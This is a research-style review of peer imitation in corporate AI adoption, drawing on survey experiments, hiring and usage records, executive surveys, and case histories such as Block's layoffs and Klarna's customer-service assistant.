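The information mainly affected how much firms planned to invest. About three quarters of uninformed firms already expected to invest something in AI, and the estimated effect on whether a firm invested at all was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This makes the two experiments easier to reconcile. The Italian experiment asked whether firms would use AI, so a firm that already planned to could not switch from no to yes. It could still have raised its budget, but the Italian survey did not ask about budgets after giving the information.

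### What German firms did a year later

Both experiments recorded plans, which firms may not carry out. *Innovation Across Borders*, the registration of the European trial (Baumann 2026), notes that a firm may learn that it lags behind its competitors but lack the cash or credit to respond. *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the registration of the Italian trial, describes a plan to ask some firms about their actual adoption a year later, but the results Cullen and colleagues had published by February 2026 cover only the first survey.

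*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) followed firms over time, using a large German business survey. The trial's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), describes a plan to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would receive no information, another would read about recent studies that found large productivity gains from generative AI, and the third would learn how many firms in its own industry had adopted AI.

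After receiving the information, firms raised their estimates of AI's potential to increase productivity, but remained as uncertain as before. When the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, these changes in belief made the firm more likely to adopt AI within a year. This is the best evidence that such information can change what firms do as well as what they say. But firms can form beliefs about productivity from published studies as well as from their rivals' example, so the result does not measure imitation alone.

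News about competitors led firms that already used AI to cut their prices and made firms that had not yet adopted it more optimistic about their business.

### Learning from rivals or fearing them

The price cuts in Germany look like rivalry, since a firm that thought it was ahead has reason to compete harder on price when it discovers that many competitors have the same technology. The other firms' optimism is more consistent with learning, because news of falling behind should make a firm gloomier unless it also concludes that AI will be useful to it.

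The weak response to foreign firms fits both explanations. A Portuguese retailer loses few customers to a German one, and it may also doubt that what works in Germany will work in Portugal. But firms that received higher foreign figures raised their forecasts for their own country, so they evidently thought foreign experience had some relevance at home. This slightly favours rivalry as the explanation.

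Both research teams looked for further evidence in market concentration. A monopolist could learn from firms elsewhere but would have no competitor to fear. If rivalry is the main reason for copying, firms should therefore react more strongly in less concentrated markets, where more companies share the sales. The two experiments gave opposite answers:

| Reaction to one more point of expected adoption by rivals | Less concentrated markets | More concentrated markets |
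|---|---|---|
| Plans to use robots, Italy | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Share of investment going to AI, twelve countries | 0.80 | 0.42 |

Neither difference is reliable. The Italian one could easily be due to chance. In the European experiment, Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of 0.80 for less concentrated markets rests on a weak first stage. For each point by which firms had underestimated domestic rivals, the information moved their forecasts by only 0.17 points in less concentrated markets and by 0.33 points in more concentrated ones, but it changed their investment plans by about 0.14 points in both. The estimate is the change in plans divided by the change in forecasts, so it is higher for less concentrated markets mainly because forecasts moved less there.

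Concentration may be a poor measure of rivalry in any case, since two insurers were enough to start a race in the pre-emption example.

Firms could also react this way because they want to seem legitimate or avoid blame. To separate learning from the other motives, researchers could tell firms about companies that face the same conditions but serve different customers, such as a bakery chain in another part of the country. If firms are reacting because they learn from others, this news should influence them about as much as news of their direct competitors.

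### Firms underestimated their rivals

Executives in these experiments tended to underestimate how many of their rivals were using AI, which counts against the explanation that hasty deployment comes from exaggerating that number. In the uninformed half of the Italian sample, 93% of firms guessed at least 2.5 points too low, and the average guess was 24.6 points below the true figure. In the European sample, firms guessed on average that about 16% of their domestic peers had invested in AI, which was 14 points too low.

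Published figures for the European gap differ. Baumann and colleagues put it at more than 20 points in the summary of the European Central Bank's edition of their paper. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), which covers another paper on the same survey, reports an average of about 18 points, with around 80% of firms guessing too low. Larger firms were further off than smaller ones, possibly because they saw themselves as market leaders.

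Firms planned more investment after learning the true figures, whereas they should have planned less if exaggerated beliefs had been driving it. The minority that had overestimated domestic rivals did tend to lower their plans, so exaggeration can cause extra investment where it exists, but underestimation was much more common.

The size of the mistake depends on what counts as using AI. Cullen and colleagues cite an EU survey from 2025 in which 8.2% of Italian firms with at least ten employees had adopted AI. In the Bank of Italy's survey, which covers firms with at least 20 employees, the share was about 28%. A manager thinking of regular, serious use might reasonably have guessed low.

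A rush into AI may also not show up in the average firm, since more than half of the firms in the European sample had fewer than 15 employees. The directors of a large insurer might underestimate how many insurers use AI and still exaggerate what the two most talked-about ones have achieved with it. There is a hint of such exaggeration in firms' beliefs about other countries. In all twelve countries, firms believed on average that companies in Germany, France and Italy invested in AI more often than companies at home. In fact, 25% of firms in those three countries invested in AI, compared with 29% in the other nine.

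Even an accurate figure can mislead. A firm that hears that 30% of its peers have "invested in AI" may imagine working systems when most are only experimenting. At the end of 2025, 32% of the European firms used AI very infrequently, 29% moderately and only 9% significantly. The surveys also did not distinguish an office assistant that drafts emails from an agent that settles claims by itself.

None of these experiments measured whether adoption was premature or safe. A firm that raised its budget may have been making up for earlier neglect or preparing to deploy an untested system. The surveys also included no information for firms about whether their rivals had tested the technology before investing.

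Both research teams suggest that governments could speed up the spread of AI cheaply by telling firms how many of their peers have adopted it. But if many of those peers were copying others, such a campaign could spread a mistake as easily as a good idea. Publishing adopters' results, including the failures, would give firms better evidence about whether to follow.

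## Adoption records: who copies whom with AI

Randomised experiments show that firms plan to invest more in AI after learning how many of their peers have done so. Records of hiring, software use and appointments show what firms actually did, but they are harder to interpret.

### What peers have in common

Two insurers may buy the same AI agent in the same month because they serve similar customers, use the same software supplier, read the same news and have similar resources. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examined when public companies first adopted OpenAI's Enterprise product. Companies that had built up more software, research spending or administrative spending per employee were more likely to adopt it in a given year. When the analysis left out technology companies and others that spend heavily on research, only the link with research spending remained statistically clear. Companies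 with similar resources could therefore make the same purchase without watching each other.

Companies in the same industry can also adopt AI around the same time for reasons other than copying. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that the share of these large US companies using AI has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, with technology companies far ahead of the rest. Technology companies may be copying one another, but they also employ many engineers who can put AI to use.

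Employees who change jobs also make the records harder to interpret. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) treats these moves as a way AI skills and practical knowledge spread between companies. If a claims manager sets up an agent at one insurer and then at another, the second insurer appears to be copying the first, but it has also hired someone who knows how the agent performed, which is much better evidence than a rival's announcement.

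### Uncertainty about uses and returns

*How uncertainty shapes herding in the corporate use of artificial intelligence technology* (Ameye, Bughin and van Zeebroeck, 2023), an early study of herding, found significant "epidemic" effects, meaning that AI use spread from firm to firm. Uncertainty about what to use AI for reduced herding, while uncertainty about the returns from a particular use encouraged it.

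This is probably because a company with no use for AI in mind has little to copy. An insurer considering a claims agent, but unsure whether it would be worth the money, can learn something from a rival's decision to buy one. In 2023, many companies were still working out what to use AI for. Vendors now sell agents for specific jobs, such as answering customers or writing code, so more companies may be in the insurer's position, where herding is more likely.

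Later experiments gave stronger evidence that firms respond to one another. *From experimentation to scaling* (2025), by the same three researchers, also separated trying AI from using it widely. In a worldwide sample of large firms, competition had more influence on wide use than on trials. Wide use is the greater concern for premature deployment, because a small trial puts few customers at risk. But competition can push a company to expand a successful trial even if the company ignores what its rivals do with AI, so this result does not establish that the firms were copying.

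### Hiring the same skills

Companies may also copy one another's hiring. In *AI skill herding and capital investment*, Masi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how closely firms followed their peers in AI skills, first from job advertisements and then from the profiles of existing employees. They compared both measures with the equity investment the firms attracted.

Whether firms that followed their peers attracted more investment depended on the strength of their technical staff (people trained in science, technology, engineering or mathematics). For a firm that attracts $1 million a year in equity and is close to centres of AI expertise, herding in job advertisements was associated with about $630,000 more investment if its technical staff were strong, and about $510,000 less if they were weak. These sums are money from outside investors, not the firm's spending on AI or its profits.

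Herding in the skills of actual employees brought no such gain. Masi and colleagues conclude that investors respond to what firms publicly say they want to become. This would give firms a reason to adopt AI symbolically, but investors also penalise firms with weak technical staff, so they evidently look at more than the advertisements.

Sources conflict on which measure produced the result. Godoy, Zhong and colleagues' *Herding Toward AI* (2026), a conference abstract with several of the same authors, also reports a gain of about $630,000 but attributes it to herding in employee profiles. If that is correct, investors may be rewarding skills that firms really have.

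The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a firm that has just raised money can afford to advertise for the specialists everyone wants. Firms that build on the same few AI models also need similar skills, whether or not they look at one another's advertisements. And hiring AI engineers doesn't mean a firm will deploy an agent early, since good engineers may insist on a proper trial.

### Trying and keeping a coding agent at Microsoft

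Comparing people inside one company removes some of these differences. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed Microsoft software engineers from January to April 2026. The engineers could use Copilot CLI, a coding agent from Microsoft-owned GitHub that takes typed requests and carries out much of the work. The researchers excluded engineers with access to a rival agent, Claude Code, from the adoption analysis because those engineers faced a different choice.

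For each week, Murphy-Hill and colleagues recorded which engineers opened the agent for the first time and which of their colleagues had used it in the previous 14 days. They compared engineers in the same week and broad division, and allowed for seniority, length of service, past coding activity and past use of AI tools. An engineer who used the agent on at least 5 of the first 14 days counted as having kept it.

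| Engineer's situation | Change in odds of trying | Change in odds of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of colleagues under the same senior manager used the agent | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| Had been creating two or more code changes a week | +34% | +31% |
| Had used Copilot in a code editor on more than 60 days | +83% | −12% to −15% |

Each row compares engineers with those who had no such colleagues, manager or activity. A 216% rise in the odds is large, but it can still leave an engineer's chance of trying the agent low. For example, if an engineer with no colleagues using it had a 5% chance of trying it in a given week, that chance would rise to about 14%.

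Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe first use as largely social and continued use as largely dependent on engineers' work. Colleagues' use predicted trying the agent much more strongly than keeping it. It still predicted keeping it, though, and at its highest level it did so more strongly than past coding activity.

These figures may overstate imitation. Engineers under the same senior manager often work on similar software and may use the agent because it suits that software. A manager who uses the agent may also tell the team to use it. Murphy-Hill et al. acknowledge that they cannot separate coworkers' influence on each other from similarities between them.

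The agents also seem to have been worth trying. Engineers who started using Copilot CLI or Claude Code in early January completed 24% more code changes than the researchers estimated they would have without it. The gain was still 20% in March and April, although more code changes do not necessarily mean better software.

### Why the difference matters for reversals

If companies start using AI because others do, but keep it only if it suits their work, a wave of copying will lead to many reversals. Suppose 20 insurers deploy a claims agent after successful trials, and 16 keep it. Another 40 then deploy it because the first 20 did, without checking whether it suits their claims. It suits only 12 of them, and the other 28 drop it. Reversals rise from 4 to 32, and the share of deployments reversed rises from 20% to 53%, although the agent is no worse than before.

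The Microsoft engineers with many colleagues using the agent were more likely to keep it, perhaps because the colleagues could show them how to use it well. By contrast, the Wall Street analysts described earlier were more likely to drop a company later if they had followed their peers. Two weeks may also have been too short for the engineers to become disappointed.

Murphy-Hill et al. measured coworkers' use when an engineer started, so their results do not show what happens when coworkers stop. If people keep using a tool partly because those around them do, a few people stopping could lead many more to stop. Reversals would then come in clusters, as they did among the radio stations that dropped easy listening.

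Engineers who already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar alternative. An insurer that keeps its claims staff while it introduces an agent also has an alternative, so dropping the agent quickly may be a sign that the company was careful.

Adoption records can also make a switch ordered by management look voluntary. Soon after the study period ended, Microsoft announced internally that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Anyone who saw only the usage figures might conclude that the engineers had tired of Claude Code and copied one another in moving to Copilot CLI.

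### The spread of chief AI officers

Appointing a chief AI officer is one way for a company to show that it takes AI seriously. In IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), 76% of organisations had one, up from 26% a year before. Much of this rapid rise may come from a change in who answered rather than from imitation. The 2026 survey covered 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders, while the 26% appears to come from IBM's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*, for which researchers contacted more than 2,300 organisations in early 2025 to find chief AI officers to interview.

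Another survey, summarised in JD Supra's *The State of AI*, found much slower growth. Of nearly 110 large companies, 38.5% had a chief AI officer or equivalent, up from 33.1% the previous year. In most of the others, the executive in charge of data also ran AI. Some of the growth in IBM's surveys could therefore come from existing executives getting new titles. IBM found in 2025 that 57% of chief AI officers came from inside the organisation.

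Chief Executive's *A Plea To Rethink The Chief AI Officer* argues that many organisations create the post for show and then carry on as before. It also notes that the White House required US federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, which is coercive rather than mimetic isomorphism. Another 2025 finding from IBM is that 68% of chief AI officers worldwide said they start AI projects even if they cannot measure the effects. This fits the idea that companies want visible activity, but early projects in a new field are often hard to measure, whatever the motive.

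There are also practical reasons for the role. In IBM's 2025 survey, a typical organisation used 11 generative AI models and planned to use at least 16 by the end of 2026. Someone has to decide which ones to buy and who may use them, especially once trials become permanent. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey of 116 company leaders in which only 34% of senior executives said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI.

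IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* concedes that growth in the role "can look like froth" but reports that companies with such an officer earned a 5% higher return on their AI investments. Companies that already do well with AI may be more likely to create the post, and IBM sells AI services to the people who hold it. Authority is a better test of whether an appointment is symbolic. In the 2025 survey, 61% of chief AI officers controlled their organisation's AI budget, so a large minority did not.

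### Block's job cuts and its share price

On 26 February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team using AI tools could do more and do it better. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, reports that the shares rose more than 26% in after-hours trading, from a close of $54.53 to nearly $69. Other large employers had played down the role of AI in their layoffs, but after seeing Block's shares rise, executives elsewhere could have concluded that investors would reward them for emphasising it.

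The price jump is poor evidence of that, because Block published strong results on the same day. The Motley Fool's *Block Q4 2025 earnings* (2026) lists a 24% rise in quarterly gross profit and a higher forecast for 2026. Payment Expert (2026) attributed the jump to that forecast and to lower costs. Cutting 40% of its workforce makes a company look more profitable whatever reason it gives for the cuts. However, Block also expected to pay $450 million to $500 million in restructuring charges, according to the filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha.

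Dorsey attributed the cuts to improvements in AI. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* that Block's leaders experimented with new models over the December holidays and found them much more powerful. They then worked out how few people Block needed to keep its services running, satisfy regulators and meet its growth targets. They went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in about three weeks, and kept some extra staff in case they had made mistakes, which Dorsey said they had. The account does not describe Block copying a rival, but the decision could still have been premature, because three weeks is little time to test whether AI can take over the work of 4,000 people. Whether it was premature depends largely on what Block had already learned from using AI, including Goose, a tool it had built itself.

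Block may also have been overstaffed. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of its workforce was at risk during annual performance reviews.

Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, answered this objection with figures for gross profit per employee (Fortune, 2026). The figure was about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. Most of the last increase comes from the cuts, because without them the forecast 18% growth in gross profit would raise the figure to only about $1.2 million. The earlier increases are better evidence that Block was becoming more efficient, but a company that had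 grown to around 13,000 people could also achieve them by shedding staff it did not need.

In its next shareholder letter, Block (2026) reported results above its forecasts and raised its expected growth in gross profit for the year to 19%. In August, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reported Dorsey's view that Block was releasing products faster and that other businesses could follow the same strategy. The financial results support the investors who expected higher profits, but Block's profits would also have risen if much of the work it eliminated had been unnecessary.

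Researchers could test whether investors reward the mention of AI by comparing companies that announced similar-sized job cuts, some citing AI and others not, on days when they published no other financial news.

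## Executive surveys and measured returns

Block's leaders carried out the cuts about three weeks after they began considering making the company much smaller. Researchers can help establish whether other companies were in a similar hurry by surveying executives about their spending, any job cuts and what AI has done for the business so far.

Consulting and technology firms ran several of the best-known surveys. IBM (2025) asked chief executives about their investments, and Gartner (2026) asked large companies about automation and job cuts. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of McKinsey's annual survey. HRTech Cube's *Study* announces a survey by Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan. Economists at central banks and universities produced the other two surveys, which are reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the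 Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries | February to April 2025 | IBM, which sells AI services, with Oxford Economics |
| Gartner | 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using automation | Third quarter of 2025 | Gartner, which sells advice on technology |
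| Davenport and Srinivasan | 1,006 top executives in 11 countries | December 2025 | Return on AI Institute, research partner of the training company Scaled Agile |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 finance executives, mostly from a US panel | November 2025 to January 2026 | Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | Three central banks and Macquarie University |
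| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries | May and June 2026 | McKinsey, which sells advice on AI |

The central banks' surveys are the most reliable guide to what AI has done so far. In the US and UK panels that Yotzov and colleagues used, staff check who the respondents are and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to 80% of respondents may be impostors when an online survey pays for answers from a select group such as executives. But half the firms that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed had 118 employees or fewer, so their answers may not apply to the large companies that Gartner studied.

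### Investing before the value is clear

In IBM's survey, 64% of chief executives said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Because the statement covered "some technologies", an executive who had once bought an unproven cloud system could agree with it. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology. At least 27% therefore said they invest early because they risk falling behind, but did not agree that being fast and wrong is better.

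IBM stands to gain from that fear. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the study's foreword that leaders who do not use AI and their own data are "making a conscious business decision not to compete".

The chief executives also said that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return. Whether that is a bad record depends on how many of the initiatives were trials and how many were deployments, which IBM's figure does not distinguish. The insurer from the first section could run a trial for $0.2 million, or deploy at once and lose $3 million if the agent failed. If it ran four trials and one led to a successful deployment worth $3 million, it would be $2.2 million better off. If it made four deployments without trials and one succeeded, worth $4 million, it would be $5 million worse off.

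Among respondents to McKinsey's survey at companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share whose company was scaling up AI agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. Yet the share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Large companies were evidently expanding their use of agents without waiting for clear profits. They may still have had good evidence about particular agents, since an agent that handles claims can save an insurer money long before the savings are visible in company-wide profits.

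### The job cuts that did not happen

In the summer of 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in respondents does not explain the gap. Respondents also overestimated job growth from AI, which 13% had expected and 8% reported. The 2026 survey counted only changes of at least 3% and took place slightly less than a year after the forecasts, so it missed some smaller or later cuts.

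Most of the companies that expected cuts had therefore made only small cuts or none. This is evidence of exaggerated expectations rather than hasty dismissals. Being wrong did not make respondents more cautious, however, and 39% expected AI to reduce their workforce in the following year.

In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, only 2% of organisations had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use, but nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* adds that 60% had reduced their headcount in anticipation. The figure in the title of the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) appears to come from dividing 60% by 2%, which compares anticipatory cuts of every size with large cuts alone. The 60% also includes planned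 cuts, according to a passage of the report that HCAMag quotes.

The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with the central banks' results. More than 90% of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. Some of the difference comes from company size and some from wording, since a company that cuts 200 jobs and fills 200 others has reduced some teams but not its total workforce. Still, 60% is probably too high for companies in general.

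Respondents to the central banks' surveys expected modest job losses. Yotzov and colleagues report an average expected fall in employment of 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Baslandze and colleagues found essentially no effect in 2025 and an expected fall of nearly 0.4% in the US in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs (95% confidence interval 78,000 to 925,000). Large companies expected to lose workers, while small ones expected to gain a few.

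British executives who predicted a fall in employment expected about two thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people rather than from dismissals. A hiring freeze in anticipation of AI can be reasonable, because a new employee may stay for years and the company has to guess what work there will be by then. If it guesses wrong, it can start hiring again.

Laying people off before AI can do their work is harder to justify. An insurer that dismisses its claims handlers before the agent works loses their labour immediately, when it could have kept them until the agent was ready. It gains from dismissing them early only if it needs the money, in which case it is cutting their jobs to fund AI, or if it did not need the handlers, in which case AI is largely an excuse. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes companies that laid off staff before investing in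 AI, to free up money for it.

Counts of layoffs attributed to AI can include jobs that no AI system has taken over. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that employers attributed 49,135 layoffs to AI in the first months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Angelo notes that some of these companies were cutting jobs to pay for data centres and other AI infrastructure.

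### Job cuts and returns

About 80% of the companies in Gartner's survey reported workforce reductions. The rate was nearly the same among companies with higher returns from automation as among those with modest or negative returns.

Gartner surveyed only companies that were testing or using automation, so the 80% can't be compared with a figure for companies that weren't. S&P Global found that 83% of the companies in a worldwide index of about 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, so many of Gartner's respondents might have cut jobs without any automation. Gartner's analyst Helen Poitevin told Angelo that the cuts looked like a "one-time exercise by many in small amounts".

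The lack of a link between job cuts and returns does not prove that the cuts were useless. Suppose 80 of 100 companies with good returns cut jobs because agents had taken over the work, and 80 of 100 with poor returns did so because they were short of money. The rates would be identical even though the first group had gained from replacing workers. But the result does imply that outsiders can learn very little from a job cut about whether a company's AI works, so a board that copies a rival because the rival has cut jobs is relying on a poor signal.

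Investors seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Ma and colleagues studied hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. When companies announced AI-related layoffs, their share prices hardly moved on average, and in more than half of cases they fell or barely changed. Block's jump was therefore exceptional, and executives who expected a similar one would usually have been disappointed.

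Cutting jobs early may also make AI less useful, because employees who fear that AI will replace them have little reason to help make it work. Ma and colleagues analysed employees' reviews of their companies and found that comments about AI became much more negative after AI-related layoffs. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive, but low productivity could instead be what causes the negative views, since people at a struggling company have more reason to worry about their jobs.

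Baslandze and colleagues also found no reliable link between wanting to cut labour costs and higher productivity. The firms that gained most in revenue per worker tended to use AI to improve their products or reach customers. Few firms aimed mainly to cut costs. On a scale from 0 to 4, executives rated lower labour costs at 2.0 as a reason to invest, compared with 2.9 for more efficient production.

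### Gains that arrive late

The best defence of early adoption is that profits in the first year or two are a poor measure of its value. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers, so a company that had waited for proof in the statistics would have started years late.

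Baslandze and colleagues found a similar gap for AI. They asked finance executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker, and separately how it had changed revenue and employment. The second pair of answers gives an implied gain:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI.

For 2025, the executives perceived an average gain of 1.8%, but their other answers implied only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think most of the difference is a delay, because a better product or faster process takes time to bring in sales. The executives' forecasts for 2026 implied a gain of 1.8%, the same as they had perceived for 2025. The two figures also roughly matched in each of four broad sectors, which suggests a lag of about a year.

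The match depends on a forecast, though, and executives who were too optimistic about 2025 could also be too optimistic about 2026. Fortune (2026) paraphrased John Graham, one of the paper's authors, as saying that the gains executives see today are more of a wish than a realised fact. The executives in these panels have a good record of predicting their own sales a year ahead, but much less practice at predicting the effects of AI.

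Yotzov and colleagues found even smaller gains so far. In their survey, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. A Bank of England presentation of the results shows that the question was about sales per employee. An agent that saves a claims handler an hour a day does not raise that figure until the insurer sells more policies or employs fewer people.

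Other research suggests that executives may be missing existing gains. In a report for HSBC, Cebr (2026) cites research by the Bank for International Settlements on over 12,000 firms in Europe and the US. Adopting AI raised these firms' revenue per employee by about 4% without reducing employment in the short term. An executive could easily overlook a 4% gain among everything else that affects sales. If the estimate is right, early adoption paid off for many firms that kept their workers.

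Early adopters may also gain experience that latecomers cannot buy. In McKinsey's survey, 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned the way they work, compared with a quarter of the others. Redesign takes time and experience, so a company that starts later will probably finish it later. But the group's share of respondents was no larger than in 2025, even though more companies had been using AI widely for a year. If a year of experience alone brought large profits, the share should have begun to grow.

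Many firms waited to invest in AI. About 41% of those surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues had not invested in 2025, and 42% of these non-investors, or about 17% of all the firms, considered the technology too immature. Those that invested were often spending little. Median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000, in a sample with median revenue of $46 million. Most of these firms were buying subscriptions and training, which is a cheap, low-risk way to learn.

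The argument that gains come late supports using AI early, but gives less support to letting it work alone or replace staff. An insurer can learn a great deal while an agent drafts answers for claims handlers to approve, and the handlers will notice mistakes that customers would otherwise discover.

### How quickly the evidence changed

All of these surveys except McKinsey's latest were complete by January 2026, and AI agents have improved greatly since the surveys began. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent achieved this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other recent models, Claude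 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

Whether a deployment is premature therefore depends on its date and the model used. A company that dismissed its designers in October 2025 and gave whole projects to an agent acted prematurely, unless its own trials had shown much better results. Later progress does not change that. A company considering the same step in November 2026 has a far stronger case, though even the best agent would fail on nearly three projects in five. The choice of agent also matters, since one succeeds about twice as often as its close rivals.

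The index covers complete projects of many kinds, so it is a poor guide to any single task. A claims agent could have worked well in 2025, when the best score was 2.5%, and another could fail today. The firms that called AI too immature in late 2025 were right about complete freelance projects, but some of them may have missed simpler uses that already worked.

Old trials quickly lose their value. An insurer whose agent failed in late 2025 has learned little about the agents on sale a year later, and a rival's decision to reject an agent at that time is equally weak evidence. By November 2026, it was clear that companies that had expected AI to improve greatly had been right, including some that had frozen hiring, though this does not show that they had good reasons to expect it.

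Rapid progress is often given as a reason to hurry, but it can be a reason to wait. In the first section, the insurer thought its agent had a 50% chance of working, which made immediate deployment worth $0.5 million and a trial worth $1.3 million. Suppose it can be confident that a new model will arrive in six months and raise the chance to 80%. If it does nothing until then and deploys the new model for the remaining 18 months, the expected value is

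0.8 × $3 million − 0.2 × $3 million = $1.8 million.

Waiting is now better than either of the other choices. The advantage would shrink if the insurer could deploy today's agent and switch to the new model before the old one had done much damage, or if staff learned from using the old one how to get more from the new one.

### Asking executives why they invested

None of the surveys measures how much of this activity was herding. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to rate nine named reasons for investing in AI, but executives could mention keeping up with competitors only under "other". The ratings would therefore look much the same whether or not firms were copying one another.

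IBM did ask about falling behind, but any of the four reasons for copying described in the first section could explain that fear. Similarly, an executive who cut jobs "in anticipation" of AI may have relied on an internal trial, a vendor's forecast or a competitor's press release.

Executives may also prefer not to admit that they copied others. Researchers could reduce this problem with a list experiment. Half of the executives would see four ordinary reasons for their last AI project, and the other half would see the same four plus "our competitors were doing it". Each would report only how many reasons applied. Averages of 2.1 and 2.5 would mean that about 40% of executives had counted the extra reason, without revealing which ones. The method would still miss executives who were unaware of being influenced. In the European experiment described earlier, firms that learned how many of their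 peers had invested in AI planned to invest more themselves, and many of their executives might sincerely have attributed the increase to the technology's merits.

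## Case histories of AI deployments that were reversed

A company's history can supply details that a survey leaves out, such as what evidence the company had when it deployed an AI system and how much of the system it kept after reversing its decision. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Ford and the driverless-taxi company Cruise all made widely reported reversals between 2023 and 2026. Of the four, only Cruise had to take its AI out of service altogether.

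### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, introduced an AI customer service assistant that used OpenAI's technology in January 2024. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* reproduces the first-month results that Klarna announced on 27 February, which OpenAI also published. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

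These measures are useful because repeat inquiries would rise if the assistant ended chats without solving the problem. But they were collected after the launch, so they do not show what Klarna knew when it made its decision. An average can also hide a decline in some types of chats. Suppose 80% of chats are simple and 20% are difficult. If customers' ratings rise from 4.0 to 4.2 for the simple chats and fall from 4.0 to 3.2 for the difficult ones, the average stays at 4.0.

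Klarna does not seem to have been following rivals. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted it to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", according to Fortune (2024). But other companies wanted to copy Klarna. Sequoia, an investment firm with a stake in Klarna, wrote on the page for its podcast episode *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that every company it talked to was asking how to get "the Klarna customer support thing". A company that copied Klarna that spring was relying on one month of results, which Klarna had selected and had good reason to advertise. Like the New Mexico villagers who planted hybrid corn, it would have seen the advantages before the drawbacks.

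Siemiatkowski acknowledged in 2025 that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that in mid-2025 he said people would provide a VIP service while AI handled the easy questions. Klarna began recruiting its own customers as agents who could log in when demand was high.

This was a partial retreat, and the assistant's workload kept growing. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 853 agents, about 22% more than at launch, and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). In February 2026 Mukherjee reported for Reuters that Klarna still credited AI with helping it grow rapidly with a smaller workforce. On 17 November 2026 Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage that can find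 and buy products. On the same day, PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) covered the company's tests of shopping by AI agents.

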